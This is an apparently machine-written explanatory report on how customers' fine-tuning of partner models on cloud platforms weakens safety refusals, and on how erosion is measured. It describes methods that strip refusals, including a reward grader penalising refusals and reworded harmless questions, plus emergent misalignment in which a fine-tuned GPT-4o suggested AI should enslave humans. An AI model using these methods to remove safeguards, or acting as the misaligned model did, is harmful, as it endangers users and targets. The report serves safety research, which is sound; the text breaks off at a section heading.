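# Customer fine-tuning of partner models on cloud platforms: how it weakens safeguards, what platforms check and who is accountable

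## What a cloud customer changes when fine-tuning another company's model

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input, and fine-tuning changes some of these numbers or adds new ones. Cloud platforms sell fine-tuning as a service. On Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), or Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, a customer can take a model built by OpenAI, Meta or another developer, train it on their own examples and use the result. The model as its developer released it is called the base model, and the customer's altered version is called a derivative.

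Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101* sorts a company's options into using an existing model, adapting one and training a new one. Fine-tuning is a way of adapting one, and the reasons for choosing it are mostly ordinary. It can give better results than written instructions alone, and it allows shorter prompts, which cost less and get faster answers.

Developers also give their models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. The effects of that training are stored in the same weights that a customer's fine-tuning job alters, so refusals can weaken as a side effect, sometimes even when the customer's examples contain nothing harmful. In this report, "safeguard erosion" means this weakening. How much it matters, and who could notice it in time, depends a good deal on what the customer changes, what stays the same, and which company can see each part.

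### The parties

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer its account holders' questions. OpenAI developed the base model and gave it its safety training. Microsoft, as the platform, stores the model, runs the training job and then runs the derivative. The bank, as the customer, chooses the training examples and decides what the assistant is for. The derivative mainly affects account holders, but it can also affect outsiders, such as someone who receives a scam letter that a user got the assistant to write.

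OpenAI knows how it trained the model to refuse, but doesn't choose the bank's examples. The bank knows its examples and its purpose, and very little about the safety training. Microsoft handles both the data and the model, but may not know what the bank intends. The account holders know none of this and had no say in it. One company can fill two of these roles, as Amazon does when a Bedrock customer fine-tunes one of Amazon's own Nova models. Responsibility is harder to assign with partner models, where the developer and the platform are different companies.

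### One job, from upload to deployment

Suppose the bank has used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Foundry for some time and now wants to fine-tune it. In a similar real case, the company Decagon AI fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for its customer service agents and got better accuracy and substantially faster responses, according to AliciaFrame (2025), writing for Microsoft.

The procedure in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* starts with a file of examples. Each line holds one conversation: a system message with standing instructions, a question such as "Why did the machine decline my card abroad?", and the answer the bank would like to see. Foundry will not start a job with fewer than ten examples. Microsoft recommends beginning with 50 well-made ones and regards hundreds or thousands as good practice. When the bank uploads the file, Foundry automatically confirms its format,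 its text encoding and its size, which must stay under 512 megabytes. (Those tests concern the form of the file. Microsoft also runs a data check on the content and a model check on the derivative.)

The bank then picks the base model, the training method and the training location. The "standard" tier keeps the data in one region, while the cheaper "global" tier copies data and weights to wherever there is capacity. The bank can also set how many times training runs through the whole file (each run is an epoch), how many examples are used for each update to the model, and how large the updates are. Most customers can leave these settings at their defaults, but they determine how much training changes the developer's model.

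Training takes minutes to hours, and the bank can watch two kinds of measurement while it runs. The loss measures how improbable the wanted answers are according to the model, and should fall. Token accuracy is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly, so five right out of six gives 0.83. Both are calculated on the bank's own training and validation examples. If those are all about cards and mortgages, both measures can look excellent while the model gets worse at handling requests for phishing emails, because the examples include no such requests.

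Foundry saves a checkpoint, a working version of the derivative, after each epoch, and the last three remain available when the job ends. Someone with the Foundry Owner role then deploys one; ordinary users can train but not deploy. The bank's software then sends questions to the derivative like any other hosted model, and the bank pays for hosting by the hour even when nobody uses it. The bank can later train the derivative again on new examples, so a model in use may have had several rounds of training since OpenAI released the original.

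### Three ways to train

The bank's job is an instance of supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies requests paired with the answers the model should give. For a request x and a wanted answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the model gives to each next token of the wanted answer. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training pushes the weights towards making the bank's answers likely. The formula has no term for behaviour that the examples leave out. Nothing in it rewards the model for keeping its refusals, and nothing in it penalises them either.

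Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The bank might pair a patient reply to a complaint with a curt one. The common version, and the one Foundry offers, is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write p for the model in training, p₀ for a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start, y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss is then

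L = −log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The frozen copy might look like protection for the safety training. It is a limited one, since the comparison with p₀ covers only the answers in the customer's own pairs.

Reinforcement fine-tuning does not need example answers. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes a loop in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains the model on the scores. GRPO usually subtracts the average score for the prompt from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. If the bank wants correct decisions on disputed card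 payments and scores four attempts 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the spread are both 0.5. The two right answers get +1 and the two wrong ones −1, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them. That fits AWS's advice to use supervised fine-tuning first when rewards are always zero, and that reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary when rewards are already above 95 per cent.

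The customer influences the model mostly through the scoring rule. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a customer can score answers by comparing them with a reference text, asking another language model to grade them, running Python code, or combining several such graders. Each training conversation must end with the user's message, so a file could contain only innocent questions while the grader deducts points whenever an answer contains "I can't help with that". Anyone who read only the file would not see that rule. The bank might write it in good faith, because it finds unhelpful answers annoying.

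Bedrock has offered reinforcement fine-tuning since 3 December 2025, when AWS published *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025). The 66% figure is AWS's own average.

### Low-rank adapters

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and platforms often avoid it. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on Foundry, and some Bedrock workflows support it too, according to Educative, a site that sells programming courses. The weights of a model come in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

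W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number that whoever sets up the training chooses. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or about 0.8 per cent as many. In the usual set-up B starts at zero, so the derivative begins as an exact match of the base model and departs from it as training proceeds. (Microsoft describes LoRA as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one. Strictly, W keeps its full rank, and only the change to it is low-rank.)

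An adapter with less than one per cent as many parameters as W can still do disproportionate damage. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can shift every entry of W. Its low rank restricts the change to 16 independent directions but does not limit how far the model moves along them. The original weights, including whatever the safety training put there, remain unchanged in W, but the bank's customers use a model that runs on W + BA. Removing the adapter restores the base model.

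Small adapters also make it cheaper to run several fine-tuned versions of a model. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* describes a preview, opened in October 2026, that lets a customer deploy several adapters without separate computing capacity for each. A bank could then run one version for mortgages, another for complaints and a third for staff. Each would need its own safety test because each behaves differently.

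### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Fine-tuning can change whether a model refuses a request, because refusals depend on weights that make refusing text more probable than complying text. It does not change safeguards that run outside the model, such as content filters and account monitoring. A content filter is a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers while the model is in use. Account monitoring checks for signs of misuse across many requests from a customer or user.

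The system message falls between the two. The bank can write "never give advice on avoiding tax" into it, and no training job will delete that sentence. But the derivative may not obey it, because following instructions depends on the weights, which fine-tuning changes.

A derivative can have much weaker safeguards than its base model while the product around it still blocks a good deal of harmful content, though how much depends on the filter. Suppose an account holder asks the assistant how to word a mortgage application so that the lender overlooks a debt. A base model with its safety training intact would quite likely decline, or at least warn against it. A filter that looks for violence, hate and sexual content may let both the request and the answer through, because they read like ordinary banking talk. The filter also belongs to the platform, so anyone who holds the weights and runs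 them elsewhere has only the safeguards trained into the model, unless they add their own filters.

### How testers measure the loss

Measuring safeguard erosion takes a fixed set of harmful requests and a judge, which is a person, a rule or (most often now) another language model that decides whether each response complied. Testers put the same requests to the base model and to the derivative. The attack success rate is the share that a model answers instead of refusing:

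attack success rate = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests asked.

The word "attack" misleads slightly, since many test requests are plain questions with no trick in them.

In an invented example, the base model answers 15 of 500 harmful requests (3 per cent) and the bank's derivative answers 90 (18 per cent). The increase can be reported as 15 percentage points or as sixfold, so a writer can choose the figure that sounds more alarming or more reassuring. With 500 requests, the 95 per cent margin of error from chance is about 3.4 points either side of 18 per cent, which leaves no doubt about a rise of this size. With 50 requests, the margin would be nearly 11 points.

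The judge is a larger source of error. A crude judge counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "I'm sorry" and as compliance otherwise, so it marks as safe a response that apologises and then gives the recipe. Derivatives can also give answers that are hard to classify. If asked how to build a bomb, the bank's assistant might tell the customer to visit the nearest branch. This neither refuses the request nor helps with it, so two reasonable judges could score it differently. Some judges therefore grade how harmful the content of an answer is, which is closer to what people care about but harder to do consistently.

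Test conditions also affect the result. Microsoft warns that a derivative may not perform as expected under a system message other than the one it was trained with, so a tester who leaves out the bank's message is measuring behavior the bank's customers never see. Testing with the platform's content filter both on and off is useful, because the first result describes the whole product and the second describes only the weights.

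### Managed, self-run and imported models

The bank used managed fine-tuning, in which the platform runs the training and the customer supplies data or a scoring rule. The customer usually doesn't receive the weights. The platform can inspect more in this arrangement than in any other, because it holds the customer's file, the settings and the fine-tuned model.

Microsoft's *AI on Azure* treats training and serving a model as separate jobs, of which a platform may manage one, both or only part of each. In self-run training, the customer writes the training program and rents the machines. Foundry now has a version of this. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, announced a public preview of Programmed Training on 24 November 2026, in which the customer writes the training loop and Foundry runs the processors. A customer who controls the loop can choose the loss function, so an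 inspector can learn less from the data file than in a standard supervised job.

Customers can also train a model elsewhere and import it. According to Educative, Bedrock's custom model import takes externally trained weights and runs them on Amazon's infrastructure. The platform may never have seen the training data, so it can test the finished model but can't check the data unless the customer provides it.

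Self-run training and import both require weights that the customer can obtain. In practice this means open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and change. The platforms have been investing in these models. Microsoft made Managed Compute generally available in November 2026. *Serve open models in production with Foundry Managed Compute* (Bableshwar, 2026) describes the service as a way to run open models on dedicated processors. Amazon followed in December with Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. According to *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026), Ergo is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, and companies can run it on their own machines.

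### What customers can fine-tune in December 2026

The choice of partner models has shrunk over the year and shifted towards open-weight ones. The table covers managed text-model fine-tuning on Bedrock and Foundry, and OpenAI's own service for comparison. The Bedrock rows combine the models listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* on 30 July with the dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* as of early November. The Foundry rows use model lists from May and June and Microsoft's retirement schedule as of 9 June. Either company may have added models since.

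| Base model | Where | Method | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock (Oregon) | Supervised | No new jobs since 10 March; retired there 10 September |
| Llama 3.2 (four sizes) | Bedrock (Oregon) | Supervised | No new jobs since 7 January; retired 7 July |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | Bedrock (Oregon) | Supervised | No new jobs since 30 September; retirement due 30 March 2027 |
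| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | Bedrock (Oregon) | Reinforcement | Open since 17 February |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Foundry | Supervised; also DPO for GPT-4o | Existing customers only, until at least 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | Foundry | Supervised, DPO | Existing customers only, until at least 14 April 2027 |
| o4-mini | Foundry | Reinforcement | Existing customers only, until at least 16 April 2027 |
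| GPT-5 | Foundry | Reinforcement | By invitation |
| Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b | Foundry | Supervised | Public preview |
| OpenAI models | OpenAI's self-serve platform | Varies by model | Active existing customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |

The Bedrock closures happened because customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on a model once AWS moves it into its "Legacy" state, though they can keep using derivatives they have already made. AWS's list of fine-tunable models does not reflect this rule. At the end of July it still included Llama 3.2, which AWS had retired three weeks earlier. The only Claude model on the list was Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune only in Oregon, although it stayed in use in some other regions until November. Foundry's May list had no Claude models.

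The only fine-tuning still available for partner models on Bedrock is reinforcement fine-tuning of two open-weight models, which AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). AWS offers a wider range through SageMaker AI, its separate machine-learning service. Customers can use all three methods to train the twelve models in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), which include gpt-oss-120b and several from the Qwen and DeepSeek families.

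On Foundry, GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune. Microsoft moved GPT-5's reinforcement fine-tuning out of preview on 30 May, though customers still need an invitation, and the base model is due to retire on 6 February 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft had added the four open-weight models at its Ignite conference in 2025. For the older GPT models, what customers can do depends largely on whether they count as existing customers. Microsoft counts any subscription that has ever deployed the specific version of a deprecated model as an existing customer, and a new subscription within the same company does not inherit that status. On these older derivatives, Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) cites hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens. On the June schedule, derivatives of GPT-4o can stay deployed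 until October 2027, a year after the base model's retirement date.

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the closing dates as 7 May 2026 for organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, 2 July 2026 for those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and 6 January 2027 for everyone else. Existing fine-tuned models on OpenAI's platform will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. Microsoft's existing customers will be able to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least 1 April 2027, after OpenAI's self-serve customers have lost that option.

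## Experiments with harmless training data

Researchers have known since October 2023 that harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained that model and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on three classes of data. The first paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The second contained nothing openly harmful but taught the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. The third contained ordinary instructions and answers of the kind a well-meaning customer might upload. Researchers call training on such data benign fine-tuning, provided nobody chose the data to weaken safety. Benign fine-tuning did less damage than training on the other two classes,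 but it applies to most customers, who would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The ordinary data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with answers. One question in Alpaca, for example, is what the three primary colours are. Qi and colleagues tested the models with 330 harmful requests they had written, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI forbid in their usage policies. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. It is stricter than a plain attack success rate because evasive or half-useful answers do not count.

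After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent. When Llama 2 was trained with the officially recommended settings, its rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent on Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent on Dolly. When the team attached an image encoder to Llama 2 and trained it on questions about pictures, the rate rose from zero to 18.8 per cent. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) has since extended the finding to models that take audio input.

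### From percentages to requests

The GPT-3.5 Turbo figures for Alpaca correspond to whole numbers of requests. Of 330 requests, 5.5 per cent is 18 and 31.8 per cent is 105, so the derivative gave the worst grade of answer to 87 more requests than the base model did. With p₁ = 18/330 and p₂ = 105/330, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/330 + p₂(1 − p₂)/330 ) = 26.4 ± 5.6 percentage points,

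or roughly 69 to 105 extra requests in a set of this size. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Both models received the same requests, so the true interval is probably a little narrower.

This interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests were chosen. A second training run on the same data would produce a somewhat different derivative, and GPT-4 may grade some answers wrongly. Both sources of error are large in later experiments, but neither could plausibly explain a rise of 26 points.

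### Open and closed models

In January 2024 the same team published *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Policymakers were considering limits on open-weight models, partly out of concern for safety. The brief argues that fine-tuning access brings the risk profile of a closed model close to that of an open one, and that policymakers should worry more about downstream use than about whether a model is open or closed. The team had removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents and without access to the weights. They used harmful examples to do this, but harmless ones did part of the same damage by accident. The brief also recommends telling customers that the base model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Its example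 is a company that builds a school app and doesn't realise that its own training job removed the safety measures.

The argument is convincing for the model's weights but weaker for the safeguards outside them, which a platform keeps for as long as it hosts the fine-tuned model. Henderson and colleagues partly concede this, saying that closed models may prove easier to protect in future, though perhaps with less privacy for customers.

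### Newer models and ordinary data

Fine-tuning newer models on ordinary data sometimes has almost no effect on their safeguards. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The fine-tuned model answered about 4 per cent of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. The rate was 2 per cent after training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 3 per cent after training on 1,000 school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, also stayed near the bottom of a five-point harm scale on AdvBench after training on Alpaca.

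A Canadian government laboratory had found nearly the opposite a year earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, again with LoRA. They repeated each job five times, changing only the seed that controls the random elements of training. Every fine-tuned model answered substantially more of the 440 harmful requests than its base model. In the most variable case, Llama trained on Dolly answered between 73 and 82 per cent of them, depending on the seed and on chance in generating the answers.

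The two experiments may disagree because they used different amounts of training data. Fraser and colleagues ran five passes through 14,624 examples, so their models processed about 73,000 examples, compared with at most 4,000 in the runs by Wang and colleagues. The experiments also used different models and tests. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which covers crime and hate speech as well as milder matters such as unqualified legal or financial advice. Neither experiment isolates the effect of any one of these differences, so it would be premature to conclude that newer models have become robust.

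Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which existing Foundry customers can still train, on the same data through OpenAI's own managed platform. The fine-tuned models were on average safer than the base model. According to the job log, OpenAI tested the new model against its usage policies for about 13 minutes before enabling it, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI applied additional safety measures during training or use. Outsiders cannot tell whether the training left refusals intact or OpenAI compensated for the damage. The difference may hardly matter to a customer, as long as the fine-tuned model stays on the platform that provides the protection.

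*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's follow-up, reports even less alarming results. It tested four Llama and Qwen models on a larger set of 1,840 requests. The training tasks mostly had checkable answers, so the researchers could pick the fine-tuned version that did the task best, as a customer would. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent, or from about 94 requests to about 128. The formula above gives a rise of between 0.3 and 3.4 points. The same model became slightly safer after training on science questions. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from an unusually high 27 per cent to 8.5 per cent after the maths training.

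### Medical, legal and financial data

General instructions don't closely resemble what a bank or a hospital would upload. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used more realistic material: medical exam and research questions, court holdings and contract clauses, and financial questions with news sentences. The base models were Google's Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama. Each training job used LoRA and made three passes over the data. The results on 200 harmful requests are averages over three seeds.

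Fine-tuning weakened refusals slightly. In the two models that had meaningful safeguards beforehand, the attack success rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Half of those jobs used deliberately muddled versions of the data, which made no consistent difference. The worst case was Gemma trained on medical data, where the rate rose from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent. Financial data, the closest match to the bank's, added just under three points for both models. TinyLlama refused none of the 200 requests before fine-tuning, so the test could not show whether fine-tuning weakened its safeguards.

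*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly small changes in Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on legal, cybersecurity and engineering questions. The team tested with prompts that software had optimised to get around refusals, which is why the base model already failed 18.8 per cent of the time. After training, the average failure rate was 1.2 to 2.9 points higher. All the reported rates are multiples of one eightieth, which suggests a test of 80 requests. If so, the largest rise under any single attack, from 13.8 to 18.8 per cent, amounts to four more requests, and the margin of error is about 11 points, so chance alone could explain it. The team stopped each job once the training loss reached a fixed level, so a customer who trains for longer might see safeguards weaken more.

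The table gives the main results for ordinary and specialist data. All the experiments used LoRA except those of Qi and colleagues, who changed every weight of Llama 2 and could not control how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo. The before and after figures are comparable within a row but mostly not between rows, because the test requests and the judges differ.

| Experiment | Base model | Training data and number of examples | Before | After |
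|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions (Alpaca), up to 52,002 | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions (Alpaca), up to 52,002 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Legal, 500 | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Cybersecurity, 476 | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Engineering, 1,131 | 18.8% | 20.0% |
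| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | School maths, 7,473 | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | School maths, 7,473 | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Medical, 9,502 | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Financial, 15,000 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Legal, 15,000 | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Financial, 15,000 | 8.5% | 11.2% |

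### Harmless questions that a model tends to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* describes training data that look as harmless as Alpaca but have a very different effect on a model. Wang and colleagues took ordinary questions and had a program reword each one until the base model became more likely to refuse it, but kept the original, harmless answers. For instance, a question about how a computer virus differs from a worm became one about "two malicious computer programs", and the answer remained a plain explanation. An automatic safety classifier flagged none of the resulting examples, compared with 0.6 per cent of ordinary Alpaca.

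After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Llama-3.2-3B failed to refuse 94 per cent of the AdvBench requests. According to the paper, the model learns to answer where it would have refused, and this behaviour carries over from harmless questions to harmful ones. A Llama-3.1-8B derivative trained the same way refused 3.5 per cent of 200 everyday instructions, compared with 3.0 per cent before training, so a customer who tested only everyday tasks would notice no difference.

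A smaller experiment shows that training a model on harmless questions it initially refuses is not enough on its own to weaken its safeguards substantially. The team inserted alarming keywords into harmless questions and trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer them anyway. With four keywords at the end of each question, the base model refused 94 per cent of the training questions, but the fine-tuned model answered only 5 per cent of the harmful test requests. With the same keywords scattered through each question, the base model refused 91 per cent, and the fine-tuned model answered 69 per cent of the test requests. Presumably the model can learn to ignore words that always come at the end, but has to loosen its refusals more generally when they could be anywhere. Each condition had only one training run, but the random seed is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

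The paper's explanation, that the shift from refusing to answering does the damage, is plausible but unproven because its control experiment failed. If the explanation is right, training on the reworded questions paired with refusals should leave safety intact. It did, but only because the model then refused all everyday instructions as well. With a more varied set of refusals, the model still refused two thirds of everyday instructions.

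Somebody designed these harmless data to do harm, so training on them doesn't count as benign fine-tuning. But an honest customer might come close by accident. A bank's fraud team, for example, might well train a model on questions about how scams work because the base model keeps refusing them. The mixing experiments offer some reassurance. When reworded questions made up half of a set of 1,000, the attack success rate was 15 per cent, and when they made up 70 per cent, it was 30 per cent. But adding 1,000 dialogue summaries to 1,000 reworded questions, also a half-and-half mix, left the rate at 86 per cent. So a customer cannot judge the risk from the proportion of such questions alone.

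### Training settings

The same data can do two or three times as much damage under different training settings. Additional tests in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* vary the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each update, when training Llama 2 on Alpaca. At the recommended settings, the harmfulness rate after one pass through the data was 16.1 per cent. With a learning rate two and a half times as high, the harmfulness rate was 34.2 per cent, and when the batch size was also cut from 128 to 16, it was 46.4 per cent. Smaller batches produce more updates from the same file, and those updates are noisier. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also finds that harm grows with the learning rate, in models trained on Dolly examples chosen for their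 damaging effect. A small file is not necessarily safe, because the harm from these examples was greatest at about 50 to 100 of them and declined as the researchers added more.

Results conflict on whether more passes over the training data make a model more harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell with more training on Alpaca, from 31.8 per cent after one pass to 27.3 after three and 23.0 after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that overtraining damages the model's ability to answer at all. Fraser and colleagues saw harm rise or stay level over five passes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly saw it rise in the first pass or two and then decline, so that both of their 8B models ended close to where they began. The last checkpoint was usually also the most accurate, so a customer would deploy that one. Foundry keeps the last three checkpoints of a job, and the bank could test all three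 as a precaution, because the safest may not be the first.

LoRA may delay the erosion of safeguards but does not prevent it, since the large rises that Fraser and colleagues found came from LoRA training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals can collapse after only 100 harmless examples, and that LoRA softens this early collapse but protects less as training increases.

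The answers in the training data also affect how much safeguards erode. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained the model on them. The erosion nearly disappeared, although the questions, the LoRA set-up and the number of passes were the same. So the damage seems to come mainly from pulling the model towards unfamiliar content or style rather than from the mechanics of training. The bank should expect more erosion the further its preferred answers are from what the base model would have written.

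The system message also complicates comparisons. Qi and colleagues used the same one before and after each training job, so it cannot explain the rises they measured. Before fine-tuning, their GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5.5 per cent with Alpaca's message and 4.5 per cent with Dolly's, a difference of three requests. Fraser and colleagues list the system message among the factors they had yet to test, so their study does not show whether it matters more for a derivative. They did test temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the wording of an answer. Higher temperature made the Llama derivatives more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral.

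### What a refusal test counts

Some of the reported weakening of safeguards is due to scoring errors. Paramkusham at first reported that training on legal data had raised Llama 3.2 1B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 13 to 70 per cent. The scoring program detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the fine-tuned model used a curly one, so its refusals were missed. After the error was corrected, the rate after training was 10.2 per cent.

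Language models used as judges make other mistakes. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, it tended to answer everything, including requests for help with crimes, with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these letters as unsafe, and the measured harm rose from 27 to nearly 49 per cent. The results also depend on the test. Llama-3.1-8B trained on school maths was safer than its base model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of requests.

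Even when a failure to refuse is scored correctly, the answer may be of little use to a wrongdoer. The Llama-3.2-3B derivative that failed to refuse 94 per cent of requests in *Safety Offset Learning* had an average harm score of only 2.47, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. Many individual answers did score 5, so the danger was real, but smaller than the 94 per cent figure suggests. In a milder case from Fraser and colleagues, a Llama derivative rambled about the economy when asked for political insults to use on a mother-in-law at dinner, and the judge recorded the request as fulfilled.

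Counting refusals can also hide new harmful behaviour. Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini refused more often than the base model, but one of them produced a death threat directed at voters, and the base model had produced nothing similar.

Standard test sets also miss the harms a specialist product is most likely to cause. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) built its own sets of 201 legal and 142 financial requests because few standard ones existed. For the bank, a request for help hiding a debt from a lender is a more realistic test than a request for bomb instructions.

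The models in these experiments are small and often old. That paper dates from November 2026 but still uses some variants of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. None of the open-weight models has more than nine billion weights, while Foundry offers Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. A larger model may keep more of its refusals after fine-tuning, but it can also give a wrongdoer more competent help when it does comply. All of the experiments use supervised fine-tuning, so the measured rates do not directly apply to reinforcement fine-tuning, the only method left for partner models on Bedrock.

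## Experiments with harmful, faulty or narrow training data

Openly harmful training data weaken a model's safeguards far more than ordinary data do. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. This is unsurprising, because the examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Several teams have also found that training on faulty code or bad car advice can make a model recommend crime to people who ask about something else, which is harder to explain.

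### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned (malicious or dangerous) answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on one set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did so. The team called the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

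A model with eroded safeguards helps when someone asks for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model may suggest something harmful in reply to an innocent question. The bank's honest account holders would therefore be at risk, as well as the people targeted by dishonest ones.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) summarises the experiment's two control groups. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational. The second group's code was also flawed, so the flaws alone cannot be the cause. The context seems to matter, because slipping a security hole into a stranger's software is careless or malicious, whereas showing one to a student who asked is not.

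The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. A fairer figure is the 6 per cent rate on 48 questions chosen in advance, noted in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

### Bad advice and unpopular tastes

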